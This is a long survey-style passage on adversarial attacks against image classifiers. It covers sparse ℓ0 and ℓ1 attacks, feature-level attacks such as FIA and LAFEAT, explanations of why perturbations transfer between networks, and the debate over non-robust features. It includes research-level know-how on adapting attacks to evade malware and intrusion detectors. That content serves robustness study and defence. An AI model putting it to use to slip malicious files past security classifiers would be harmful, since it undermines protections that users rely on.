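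Cinà and colleagues didn't include JSMA among the 11 attacks they compared with σ-zero, so the evidence that σ-zero improves on JSMA is indirect. But in their main tests, σ-zero found sparser perturbations than every other minimum-norm attack, including SparseFool, which had outperformed JSMA. σ-zero is the better choice for measuring ℓ0 robustness. Saliency maps are still useful when speed matters or when somebody wants to see which inputs the attack changed and why.

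### Is influence concentrated in a few inputs?

These attacks are often said to exploit models that rely too heavily on a few inputs. Changing random pixels rarely works, which supports this view. In the FastJSMA tests, doing so fooled the model on 7.55% of CIFAR-10 images and 2.97% of ImageNet images, while FastJSMA fooled it on 43.98% and 54.89%.

But the sensitive spots are larger than single pixels. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, took successful one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 and made the same colour change at a different pixel. At a random pixel, the change worked 4.9% of the time on LeNet, a small early network, and 3.1% of the time on the much deeper ResNet. At one of the eight adjacent pixels, it worked 33.1% of the time on LeNet and 31.3% on ResNet.

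Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the patches of an image that individual units respond to. Neighbouring pixels share many of these patches, and the similar rates on two very different networks fit this explanation. But about two thirds of the attacks failed when moved by a single pixel, so the exact position still matters. Vargas and Su also traced how the change spreads through the network's layers, and found that it looked much the same in successful and failed attacks.

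JSMA's results don't show that influence has to be concentrated either. Papernot and colleagues could predict how hard an attack would be from the share of the first saliency map that was above zero, and attacks were easier when that share was larger. This measure ignores how large the saliencies are, but it suggests that JSMA benefits from many usable pixels, even though it changes only a few.

An attack limited to a few values will change only a few whatever the model is like, so its result doesn't show whether the model relies on only a few values. A better test is to cap the change to each value and see whether the attack still works. In a linear model under an ℓ1 budget, the most damaging attack puts the whole budget on the value with the largest weight. In the four-weight example, putting a budget of 0.5 on the first value lowers the score by 4 × 0.5 = 2. If no value may move by more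 than 0.25, the attacker has to split the budget between the first two values, and the score falls by only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The cap weakens the attack less when influence is spread more evenly among the top values, and in a classifier with 10,000 equal weights it would not weaken the attack at all.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran this test on six ordinarily trained neural networks, using SLIDE and ℓ1 versions of Auto-PGD and FMN. The total budget was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. For each of the 18 model-attack pairs, they tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and chose the tightest that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success.

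In all 18 settings, that cap was 32/255 or lower. The median setting kept 97% of the attack's success, while the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Auto-PGD succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. At that cap, the attack has to change at least 1,275 values to use its full budget.

The 97% matters less than how tight the caps could be, because Shirian and colleagues chose each cap so that the figure couldn't fall below 95%.

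Even when both attacks make the same total change, the uncapped attack makes a much larger maximum change to a single value. When Shirian and colleagues reran it on the ResNet-50 with its total change matched to the capped attack's, its largest change was still 0.457, compared with 0.016 with the cap. They also measured how many values effectively share the perturbation, a figure that equals the number of changed values when all the changes are the same size. It was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it.

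The cap has to apply during the search. On CIFAR-10, FMN succeeded on 91.9% of images when it searched under a cap of 16/255. Clipping its finished, uncapped perturbations to the same cap reduced its success rate to 3.8%. Those perturbations depended on large changes, but the attack could find others that didn't.

Two problems with the baseline make the retention figures less exact. For SLIDE, the capped runs also used a different projection method, so the cap isn't the only difference. And some uncapped attacks did worse than they could have. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, even though the uncapped attack also allows every capped perturbation. The selected cap of 4/255 gave 67.3%, more than the baseline but only 85% of the best result.

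The study tested ℓ1 attacks, so its result doesn't apply to ℓ0 attacks such as JSMA and σ-zero. An ℓ1 attack can compensate for a cap on the change to each value by spreading its budget over more values, which an ℓ0 attack isn't allowed to do. If eleven values each change by up to 32/255, the total change is at most 1.4, compared with up to 11 without the cap. Capped ℓ0 attacks might well fail on most images.

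Adversarially trained models varied more. On a model trained against ℓ1 attacks, Auto-PGD still worked under a cap of 32/255. A model trained against several norms needed a looser cap of 64/255. On two models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, Auto-PGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap, although SLIDE met the 95% criterion at 64/255 on one and 4/255 on the other. One plausible reason is that ℓ∞ training makes a model resist small changes to many values, so the attack has to rely on large changes. The uncapped attacks succeeded on only 8% to 29% of images for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, so the share of success kept under each cap is calculated from fewer successes.

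In ordinary image classifiers, a random pixel is usually a poor choice, but hundreds or thousands of values can have enough influence to support an attack, so the usual account is too strong. When a perturbation changes only a few values, the small number mostly reflects the limit the attacker accepted.

### Tabular data and malware

An attacker can change an image faintly everywhere or strongly in a few places. In a table of customer records or a description of a program, changing every field slightly may not be possible, because some fields are all-or-nothing, such as whether a program requests a permission. Each altered field may also take separate work or attract separate scrutiny, so the number of changed fields is a natural measure of the attacker's effort. Malware is harder to alter than an image, and Papernot and colleagues expected JSMA to make attacks on it much easier because it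 needs few changes. According to Combey and colleagues, JSMA has since become widely used in cybersecurity, including for testing systems that detect intrusions and anomalies.

JSMA's large steps also suit this kind of data. Moving a value from 0 straight to 1 is crude for a pixel but the only possible change to a yes-or-no field. σ-zero, as published, can set a value anywhere between 0 and 1, and rounding it to a valid entry could undo the attack.

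The altered input must still be one that could exist, and this imposes several kinds of constraint. The simplest fit easily into the existing algorithms:

- **Fixed fields.** An applicant for a loan can't change their date of birth. JSMA can leave such fields out of its search from the start.
- **One-way changes.** The attacker on the PDF detector could add keywords but not remove them. For such fields, JSMA uses only the map for increases.
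- **Limited ranges.** A count can't be negative, and a percentage can't exceed 100. SparseFool accepts a separate lower and upper limit for every value.

JSMA can misrank fields that depend on each other. Suppose a lender's model uses both an applicant's debt and the ratio of debt to income, and raising the debt by one unit raises the ratio by 0.5. If the target's logit has a derivative of 0.2 with respect to debt and −0.6 with respect to the ratio, JSMA would treat debt as worth raising. But raising the debt by one unit changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1, which works against the attacker. To avoid this error, the attack has to rank possible actions instead of single fields, adding up the effect on the logit from every field an action changes.

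A malware classifier's input is usually a list of measurements of the program, not the program itself, so the attacker also has to turn the altered list back into a file that still does its job. Adding an unused keyword to a PDF usually doesn't affect how the file works, but deleting a function call may break a program.

Leaving out these constraints makes a model look more vulnerable than it is, since some of the attack's successes are inputs that nobody could submit. Enforcing them only after the search can make the model look more robust than it is. Clipping at the end cut the ℓ1 version of DeepFool from nearly 100% success to 13%, even though SparseFool showed that valid sparse perturbations existed. The attack should therefore enforce the constraints during the search, so that it can try other changes when a constraint rules one out.

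## Attacks on features inside the model

The features that influential-feature attacks select are input values, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a loan application. "Feature" can also mean a pattern that an inner layer of a network detects, such as an edge or a texture. Each unit in the layer outputs a number, its activation, which depends on how strongly its pattern is present. The list of a layer's activations is its representation of the input.

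Hidden-feature attacks compute their loss from the activations of the model's inner layers, but they still change only the input, usually within an ordinary ℓ∞ bound. They differ from other attacks in degree, because any change to the pixels can affect the output only through the inner layers. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that, in the last convolutional layer, the representations of adversarial images were far from those of real images of the original class and close to those of real images of the target class.

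### Copying another image's representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start from a source image x and a guide image g, which can show completely different things. They look for an image x′ that solves

minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

Here φ gives the representation at a chosen layer, and the distance between representations is ℓ2. The budget was usually 10 on the 255-step brightness scale, and the optimiser was a version of L-BFGS.

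The attack changed the predicted labels even though its formula contains no class label. It was tested on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, with 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. In each pair, the attack altered one image, the source, to match the other, the guide, in the last layer before the logits. CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's. Other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

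At that layer, the attack reduced the distance between the source image and the guide to 12% of its original value on average. At the second convolutional layer, near the input, 66% of the distance remained.

A minimum-norm attack changes the inner layers less than a feature-based attack does. Sabour and colleagues counted the units that were active for either the source or the altered image, and measured what share was active for both. In the last layer before the logits, the share was 12% for their feature-based attack and 39% for the minimum-norm attack of Szegedy and colleagues. The minimum-norm attack only has to change the label, so it can leave more of the activation pattern unchanged.

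Sabour and colleagues ran two further tests of what the attack exploits. First, they replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and computed the perturbation from that. At least 80% of the distance remained, so the near-linearity that explains FGSM's success does not explain this attack. Second, they gave CaffeNet random orthogonal weights instead of trained ones, and the attack again left 12% of the distance. Since representations are easy to copy even in an untrained network, that ease is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

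The attack was less reliable on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, where it often needed a budget so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed on a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles when it targeted the layer just before the logits, although matching the logits themselves worked.

Because the objective needs only the layers up to the chosen one, an attacker could use it against several systems that share an image encoder. Suppose a photo labeller and a caption writer both use an unmodified copy of the encoder from CLIP. If an attacker alters a photo of a cat so that its representation matches that of a truck, both systems receive a truck's representation, so the label and the caption should both be wrong. With an attack on the labeller's output, there is no similar reason to expect a wrong caption. This reasoning assumes that the representations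 match closely and that the two copies of the encoder are identical. If either developer fine-tunes the encoder, the attack has to transfer between two different models to fool both systems.

Sabour and colleagues tested transfer between separately trained classifiers. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the guide's class. They did not run, for comparison, an output-level attack with the same budget.

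### Suppressing the features that matter

Later attacks on hidden features were designed to transfer to other models. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Zhou and colleagues showed in 2018 that attacks transfer better when they push the model's internal representation of an image away from the original. The Intermediate Level Attack of 2019 takes a finished adversarial example and increases its effect on a chosen layer.

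Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, object that such attacks distort all features indiscriminately, including ones that only the source model uses. (The source model is the one on which the attacker computes the perturbation.) Their Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) tries to pick out the features that other models are also likely to rely on:

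1. Make 30 copies of the image and blank out a random 30% of the pixels in each.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the correct logit with respect to the activations in a middle layer.
3. Add up the 30 gradients and scale the result to length one. This gives every activation a weight.
4. Multiply each activation of the current image by its weight, and add up the products. This sum is the loss.
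5. Lower the loss with ten signed gradient steps on the pixels, using momentum and staying within the budget.

Three activations and three copies are enough to show what the averaging does:

| Activation | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

B looks like the most important activation in the first copy, but its influence depends on which pixels are missing, so averaging removes it. The loss is then 0.8A − 0.4C before scaling, so the attack suppresses A, which supports the correct class, and strengthens C, which counts against it.

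FIA's loss is similar to an output-level loss because a sum of activations weighted by their gradients is a linear estimate of the correct class's logit. FIA lowers this estimate rather than the logit itself, using weights that remain reliable when parts of the image are missing.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The table compares it with three other attacks with the same budget and number of steps. MIM is iterated FGSM with momentum. PIDIM also randomly resizes the image and applies noise in patches. NRDM pushes the internal representation away from its original state without weighting the activations. "Transfer" is the average success rate on six other normally trained networks.

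| Attack | Loss computed at | Inception-v3: success on source | Inception-v3: transfer | VGG-16: success on source | VGG-16: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | Output | 100.0% | 36.7% | 100.0% | 84.4% |
| PIDIM | Output | 98.1% | 61.5% | 99.9% | 91.1% |
| NRDM | Inner layer | 90.2% | 43.9% | 93.2% | 74.2% |
| FIA | Inner layer | 98.3% | 74.0% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

FIA transferred best from both source models. But moving the loss to an inner layer was not enough by itself, because NRDM transferred worse than plain MIM from VGG-16. The weights matter more, since FIA did much worse in every case when Wang and colleagues took the weights from the unaltered image alone or used no weights.

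The attacks had the same limit on perturbation size but did not use the same amount of computation. FIA computes 30 extra gradients before its first step, and none of the output-level attacks averaged gradients over 30 altered copies. PIDIM's lead over MIM suggests that altering the image also helps an attack on the output. The comparison therefore does not show how much of FIA's lead comes from attacking an inner layer and how much comes from averaging gradients.

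Against the source model itself, the inner layer brought no advantage. On Inception-ResNet-v2, MIM succeeded on 99.3% of images and FIA on 89.2%.

FIA had mixed results against five adversarially trained networks. With VGG-16 as the source model, its average success rate was 83.3%, compared with 64.8% for the best output-level attack. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, its rate was 48.1%, lower than the 53.8% of an output-level attack that combined several transfer techniques.

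The choice of layer also affects transfer, and middle layers worked best. Wang and colleagues explain that early layers have not yet formed features specific to the object, while late layers are too closely fitted to one model.

### Inner layers of models that looked robust

Besides transfer, another reason to attack an inner layer is that a defence may protect the output better than the layers before it. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that the inner layers of networks trained on PGD examples were still highly vulnerable to perturbations. But the paper's attack based on those layers performed only about as well as PGD.

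Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features*, developed a stronger attack, LAFEAT. An inner layer has no class scores of its own, so the attacker first has to create some:

1. Freeze the model and train a small linear classifier on the activations of each inner layer.
2. Choose the most vulnerable inner layer, which is usually the second-to-last block of the network.
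3. Divide that layer's logits by the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, and do the same for the model's real logits.
4. Mix the two sets of logits and follow the gradient of their cross-entropy, with momentum and a shrinking step size.
5. Ignore the inner classifier at any step where it already answers wrongly, and concentrate on the real output.

The full attack repeats the search with several mixing weights and targets every wrong class in turn. Dividing by the gap prevents large logits from making the gradient vanish, much as the DLR loss does.

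One CIFAR-10 defence had 77.68% accuracy under PGD but only 0.22% under LAFEAT. In a simpler test, running PGD against an inner classifier alone also broke several models that had resisted PGD at the output.

But AutoAttack had already reduced that defence's accuracy to 1.35% without using inner layers. So PGD had failed on this defence, probably because of gradient masking, and attacking an inner layer is one way to avoid this problem. Robust accuracy was lower under LAFEAT than under AutoAttack for all 20 CIFAR-10 defences, but by at most 2.3 percentage points, and by 0.16 points or less for 12 of them. In the worst case, LAFEAT needed 6,000 forward passes per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack.

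Yu and colleagues also ran LAFEAT with and without the inner layer on an adversarially trained network. Robust accuracy was 47.06% under PGD, 41.21% under LAFEAT without the inner layer and 41.05% with it. LAFEAT lowered accuracy about six points further than PGD did, and the inner layer accounted for 0.16 of those points. The rest came from the loss, the step sizes and the other improvements to the search.

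Protecting the inner layers made a similarly small difference. When Yu and colleagues trained the inner classifiers and the output together on adversarial examples, robust accuracy under the full attack rose from 41.05% to 41.26%. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* had reported significant gains from adversarial training of inner layers, but it measured them with attacks that predate AutoAttack. There is little evidence that inner layers are a much easier target than the output when a network has usable output gradients.

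### Do models share their inner features?

FIA is based on the assumption that different models rely on the same features of an object, so a perturbation that suppresses those features in one model should also suppress them in another. The phrase "the same features" is imprecise, because two networks can compute identical answers from different activations.

Suppose a network has two activations, a and b, and its score is 2a. A second network computes the same two activations but stores them in the opposite order, and its score is also 2a. If an attacker lowers the first activation by 1 in the first network, the score falls by 2. But the same edit in the second network lowers b, which doesn't affect the score. A change to the pixels affects both scores equally, because the two networks give the same score to every image.

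*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two networks compute the same function but their representations differ by an invertible linear map, every input perturbation transfers perfectly. A perturbation added directly to the activations transfers fully only if the map preserves its effect on the score. If the map is a random rotation, the perturbation is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With 512 activations, its effect is typically about 3.5% as large as in the first network.

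They then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Pixel perturbations succeeded on new networks about as often as on the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Direct edits to activations worked on the attacked networks but hardly ever on new ones, except for occasional successes at the first layer, where the networks had perhaps not yet diverged much.

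None of this contradicts FIA, which changes pixels and uses the activations only to choose the direction of the change. But networks can share a weakness without sharing activations, so a perturbation's successful transfer does not prove that it suppressed the same internal feature in both networks.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) defends a looser sense of sharing, in which only the angles between features have to match. It represents each feature as a direction among the activations. To turn an input from feature j into feature k, the best change to input value i is proportional to

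vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ)

where each v is the direction of one feature. An input value is useful to the attacker if its direction leans towards k and away from j, even when it has nothing to do with either. Rotating all the directions leaves these products unchanged, so two models that differ by a rotation have the same best attack.

The paper tested this on pairs of models trained from different random seeds. When correlations in the data led the models to arrange features similarly, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 33% when features were correlated only in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated. This is good evidence that transfer depends on how models arrange their features. It does not show whether attacks transfer because the models share features or because they respond similarly to the input, since the products that define the arrangement also determine how the model responds to a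 change in each input value.

### Does similarity predict transfer?

If shared representations cause transfer, perturbations should transfer better between networks with more similar representations. Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested this on 20 standard image classifiers in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares two layers by whether they treat the same pairs of images as alike. Two layers can therefore score as similar even if their individual activations don't correspond.

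No attack showed a consistent correlation between similarity and transfer across all the networks. The most similar pair, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, had one of the lowest transfer rates. Network size predicted transfer better. Attacks computed on small, simple networks tended to transfer well, and large, complex networks were the easiest to fool with them. Wang and colleagues also found that the relatively simple VGG-16 was their best source model.

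Klause and Bunzel's one positive result came from a decision tree they trained to predict transfer rates. For targeted attacks, its predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rate in 96% of black-box cases and 91% of Carlini–Wagner cases. For all targeted attacks combined, however, only 8% of its predictions were that close, and it did slightly worse than always guessing the average.

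The positive result is weak evidence for similarity. Transfer rates for the black-box and Carlini–Wagner attacks varied by only about three points between networks, so they are easy to predict closely. The tree also received each network's number of layers, which could help it recognise the network. The test set was a random fifth of the data, so many of its networks would also have appeared in training, and the tree may have learned which networks are easy to fool.

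The negative result has limits too. All the similarity scores lay between 0.32 and 0.57, so the study could not compare very similar networks with very different ones. Its transfer rates are also puzzling, because Carlini–Wagner examples succeeded 93% of the time on other networks, while attacks on the network they were computed for averaged 87%. Minimal perturbations normally transfer badly, so some of these successes may be errors with another cause.

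### Other explanations of transfer

*RobustBlack* (2024) lists several rival explanations for why adversarial examples transfer between models. One is that two models' gradients point in similar directions, so a step that raises one model's loss also raises the other's, especially if the loss surface is smooth. Another is that adversarial examples fill large connected regions that overlap between models. A third is that transfer comes from non-robust features that different models learn from the same data. Researchers have also proposed that examples transfer better when they lie in a flat part of the loss surface, but the evidence conflicts.

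These explanations are compatible. Gradient similarity is the immediate reason a perturbation works on both models, because it makes their adversarial regions overlap. Shared features are one possible cause of that similarity, since models that learn similar features often have similar gradients.

The best recent evidence for shared features comes from adversarially trained models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations computed on these models transfer better than those computed on ordinary models. The exceptions were pairs from the same family, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, where similar architectures appear to produce similar representations. The paper also maps which image regions influenced each model and finds that the adversarially trained models relied mainly on whole objects. It argues that disturbing an object's general features affects many models. The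 maps are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, since the paper infers the cause from the regions that influenced the models.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which input regions remain sensitive to attack in different classifiers. The similarity was near zero between two ordinary models, and between an ordinary and an adversarially trained one, but consistently positive between two adversarially trained models, even with different architectures. Attack transfer followed the same pattern. Within the adversarially trained group, plain PGD transferred about as well as OPS, the strongest attack in the study designed for transfer. When models are already sensitive in the same regions, an ordinary output-level attack transfers well without targeting inner-layer features.

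## What the perturbations contain

When an attack makes a network label a dog as a frog, the perturbation may contain a faint pattern that is more common in pictures of frogs. Other networks trained on the same data would probably respond to it too. Or the perturbation may exploit a fault specific to that network, which retraining from a different random start would remove. Both cases count the same toward robust accuracy, but they need different remedies. Better training might repair a fault, but networks trained for accuracy will keep learning to use a pattern that predicts the label.

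### The case for non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue for the shared pattern in five steps:

1. Training rewards a network only for correct labels, so the network will use any pattern that predicts them, whether or not people can see it.
2. Ordinary datasets contain non-robust features, which predict the label but which a small perturbation can reverse.
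3. Ordinary networks rely on these features.
4. An attack can therefore change a network's answer by reversing them.
5. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so perturbations transfer.

For example, suppose each of 100 pixels has a mean brightness of 0.52 in one class and 0.48 in the other, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single pixel is weak evidence of the class. But the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so checking whether it is above 0.5 gives the right class 97.7% of the time. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.04 towards the other class cuts that accuracy to 2.3%, although the change to each pixel is less than half the standard deviation of its noise.

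Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such patterns and whether networks use them. They perturbed the CIFAR-10 training images so that an ordinary network assigned each one to a chosen target class, then relabelled each image with its target. The new labels look wrong to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled images, where guessing would score 10%. The new network scored 63.3% when the targets were random and 43.7% when each original class had a fixed target, such as "frog" for every dog.

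The fixed-target version is the harder test. Every training image that looks like a dog has the label "frog", so a network that learned from what people see would label the dogs in the test set as frogs and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

They also trained five architectures on the fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from that set, the more often perturbations computed on the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of the same architecture, as the fifth step predicts.

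There is other evidence that perturbations share patterns across networks. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations from many networks and found recognisable shapes, such as a frog. These shapes did more to fool networks than the rest of the perturbation, despite covering a smaller area. But averaging cancels whatever is peculiar to one network, so it can't show how much of a single perturbation is shared. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for such networks and any data distribution, perturbations contain enough class-specific features for a new network to generalise from them.

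Two early replies offered other explanations for the retraining result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unmodified images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from information in the labels about the first network's errors.

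### Perturbations built not to transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. The attack is ordinary PGD with a different loss:

loss of the attacked network for the target class + average loss of ten other networks for the correct class

Lowering this sum pushes the attacked network towards the wrong answer while keeping the other ten on the right one. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. The attack succeeded on 98.6% of images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD. Only 0.8% of its perturbations worked on a freshly trained network not used in the attack, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

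Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target retraining experiment. Training on ordinary PGD perturbations gave 23.7% accuracy on the real test set, and training on the non-transferring ones gave 2.5%. This result also limits Wallace's explanation, because the non-transferring examples are errors of the first network too, yet a new network learned almost nothing useful from them. The content of the perturbation therefore matters.

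A model can be vulnerable to small perturbations even when the data contain no fragile pattern. In another of Nakkiran's tests, a network had to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, could be made to misclassify almost every test image with changes of 0.01. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data.

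Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that the failure to learn from non-transferring perturbations strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. They are right on both points. They also replied that networks trained on the fixed-target set learn more from the perturbations than from the visible content, but this depends on the norm. In Nakkiran's replication under ℓ2, the retrained network followed the perturbation on 33.2% of test images and the visible content on 27.3%. Under ℓ∞, it followed the perturbation on 23.7% and the visible content on 40.4%.

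The definition of a non-robust feature also admits features whose fragile part does not predict the label. One example is the sum of a robust feature and a quantity that is unrelated to the label but very sensitive to small changes. The sum can still predict the label, and a small perturbation can reverse that prediction, so it meets the definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede this and rely on the retraining experiment to rule such cases out. That experiment is therefore a better guide than the definition to what a perturbation contains.

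### Features for one way of learning

A pattern can be common to many networks and still have limited use. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, one keeping the features that an adversarially trained network uses and the other keeping those that an ordinary network uses. They trained networks on each version in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. For each method, they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy from training on the original images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one.

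Perturbations transferred easily between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they shared an architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

The word "real" in their title exaggerates the disagreement. A pattern that predicts the labels of new test images is a property of the data, even if networks learn it under only one kind of training. The result does rule out the idea that non-robust features are as generally informative as the shapes and textures people see. It also adds a middle case, a weakness common to every network trained with labels but absent from networks trained in other ways.

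### Counting network-specific faults

Nakkiran showed that network-specific perturbations exist, but not how often an ordinary attack finds them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this with retrained copies of the attacked network:

1. Train four more networks with the same architecture, data and procedure, but different random starts.
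2. Average their output probabilities for the original image, and again for the perturbed image.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, which is zero when they are identical.
4. Divide by the average distance between unperturbed images of the two classes involved.

A result near 1 means the copies respond to the perturbation as they would to a real change of class. A result near 0 means they barely respond, so the perturbation exploits something specific to the attacked network. Crawford and colleagues report the share of successful perturbations with results below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10.

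A two-class example shows how strict these thresholds are. Suppose the copies assign a 95% probability to the correct class of an unperturbed image, whichever class that is. If a perturbation lowers that probability to 90%, the measure is about 0.096. To keep the measure below 0.01, the perturbation can change the probability by only about 0.4 percentage points. The copies don't change their answer until the measure reaches about 0.54, so many perturbations that fail to fool them still don't count as network-specific under any of the thresholds.

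The attack was targeted PGD with 100 steps under an ℓ∞ limit, and the main results are for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give shares of the successful perturbations.

| Training | Budget | Robust accuracy | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
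| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

On the standard network, weak attacks often exploited network-specific faults, but strong ones almost never did. Between 1/255 and 3/255, the share of successful perturbations that were network-specific fell, but their number rose because the attack succeeded on far more images. By the strictest threshold, there were roughly 6 network-specific perturbations per 100 test images at 1/255, roughly 13 at 3/255, and almost none at 5/255.

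The zero at 8/255 covers only the perturbations PGD returns. Nakkiran's attack found network-specific perturbations for almost every image at the same budget. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the answer has changed, so it may pass through a network-specific perturbation and finish with one that affects every copy.

Adversarial training reduced both weaknesses. The standard network at 1/255 and the adversarially trained network at 8/255 can be compared fairly because each lost about 27 points of accuracy. The strictly network-specific share was 23.1% for the standard network and 9.0% for the adversarially trained one.

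Two checks by Crawford and colleagues support the measure. In the first, they repeated the retraining experiments with ordinary perturbations and with Nakkiran's non-transferring kind. Ordinary perturbations gave test accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, compared with 11.3% and 7.8% for the non-transferring kind. In the second, they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to perturbed images. Images with ordinary perturbations kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Those with non-transferring perturbations kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to their correct label 85.7% of the time.

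The results depend on the dataset and the threshold. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, only 0.4% of successful perturbations at 3/255 fell below 0.01, though 34.7% fell below 0.10. The copies also have the same architecture and training method as the attacked network, so the measure can't distinguish a general pattern from the label-bound shortcuts that Li and colleagues describe.

Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on the "robust" version of a dataset gives a network some robustness. Li and colleagues found little robustness under AutoAttack and concluded that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability. When Crawford and colleagues tested a network trained this way, it had 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. Network-specific faults don't explain the gap, since only 1.6% of the successful perturbations fell below 0.01.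 The network had apparently learned non-robust features again from images meant to exclude them.

### Sharp regions of the loss

Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss for the target class around individual perturbed images. Around network-specific examples, the low-loss region was a narrow pit, so a small random change to the image was enough to leave it. Around the other examples, the loss was about as smooth as around an unperturbed image. The plots fit the result with flips and crops, but they cover only a few examples.

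Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low under the worst small shift of its weights, whereas adversarial training uses the worst small shift of the input. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 1/255, SAM cut the strictly network-specific share from 23.1% to 0.5%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 5/255, robust accuracy was 0.7% with or without SAM.

A test of whether SAM also makes the shared features more robust used a version of the FMN attack, with gradients from the retrained copies, to find the smallest perturbation that would fool the network. The average ℓ∞ size was 0.013 for both standard and SAM training, and 0.051 for adversarial training. SAM therefore protects against network-specific faults but leaves the non-robust features as fragile as before, contrary to an earlier suggestion that it makes networks learn more robust features.

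Those distances also explain the pattern in the table. For the standard network, the distance of 0.013 is about 3.3/255, and the network-specific share collapsed between 3/255 and 5/255. For the adversarially trained network, the distance of 0.051 is about 13/255, and the share collapsed only between 16/255 and 32/255.

The copies in the SAM test were also trained with SAM. If SAM makes networks more alike, more perturbations will count as shared even if the attack hasn't changed. The gain in robust accuracy at 1/255 still suggests that at least part of the protection is real.

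### The superposition explanation

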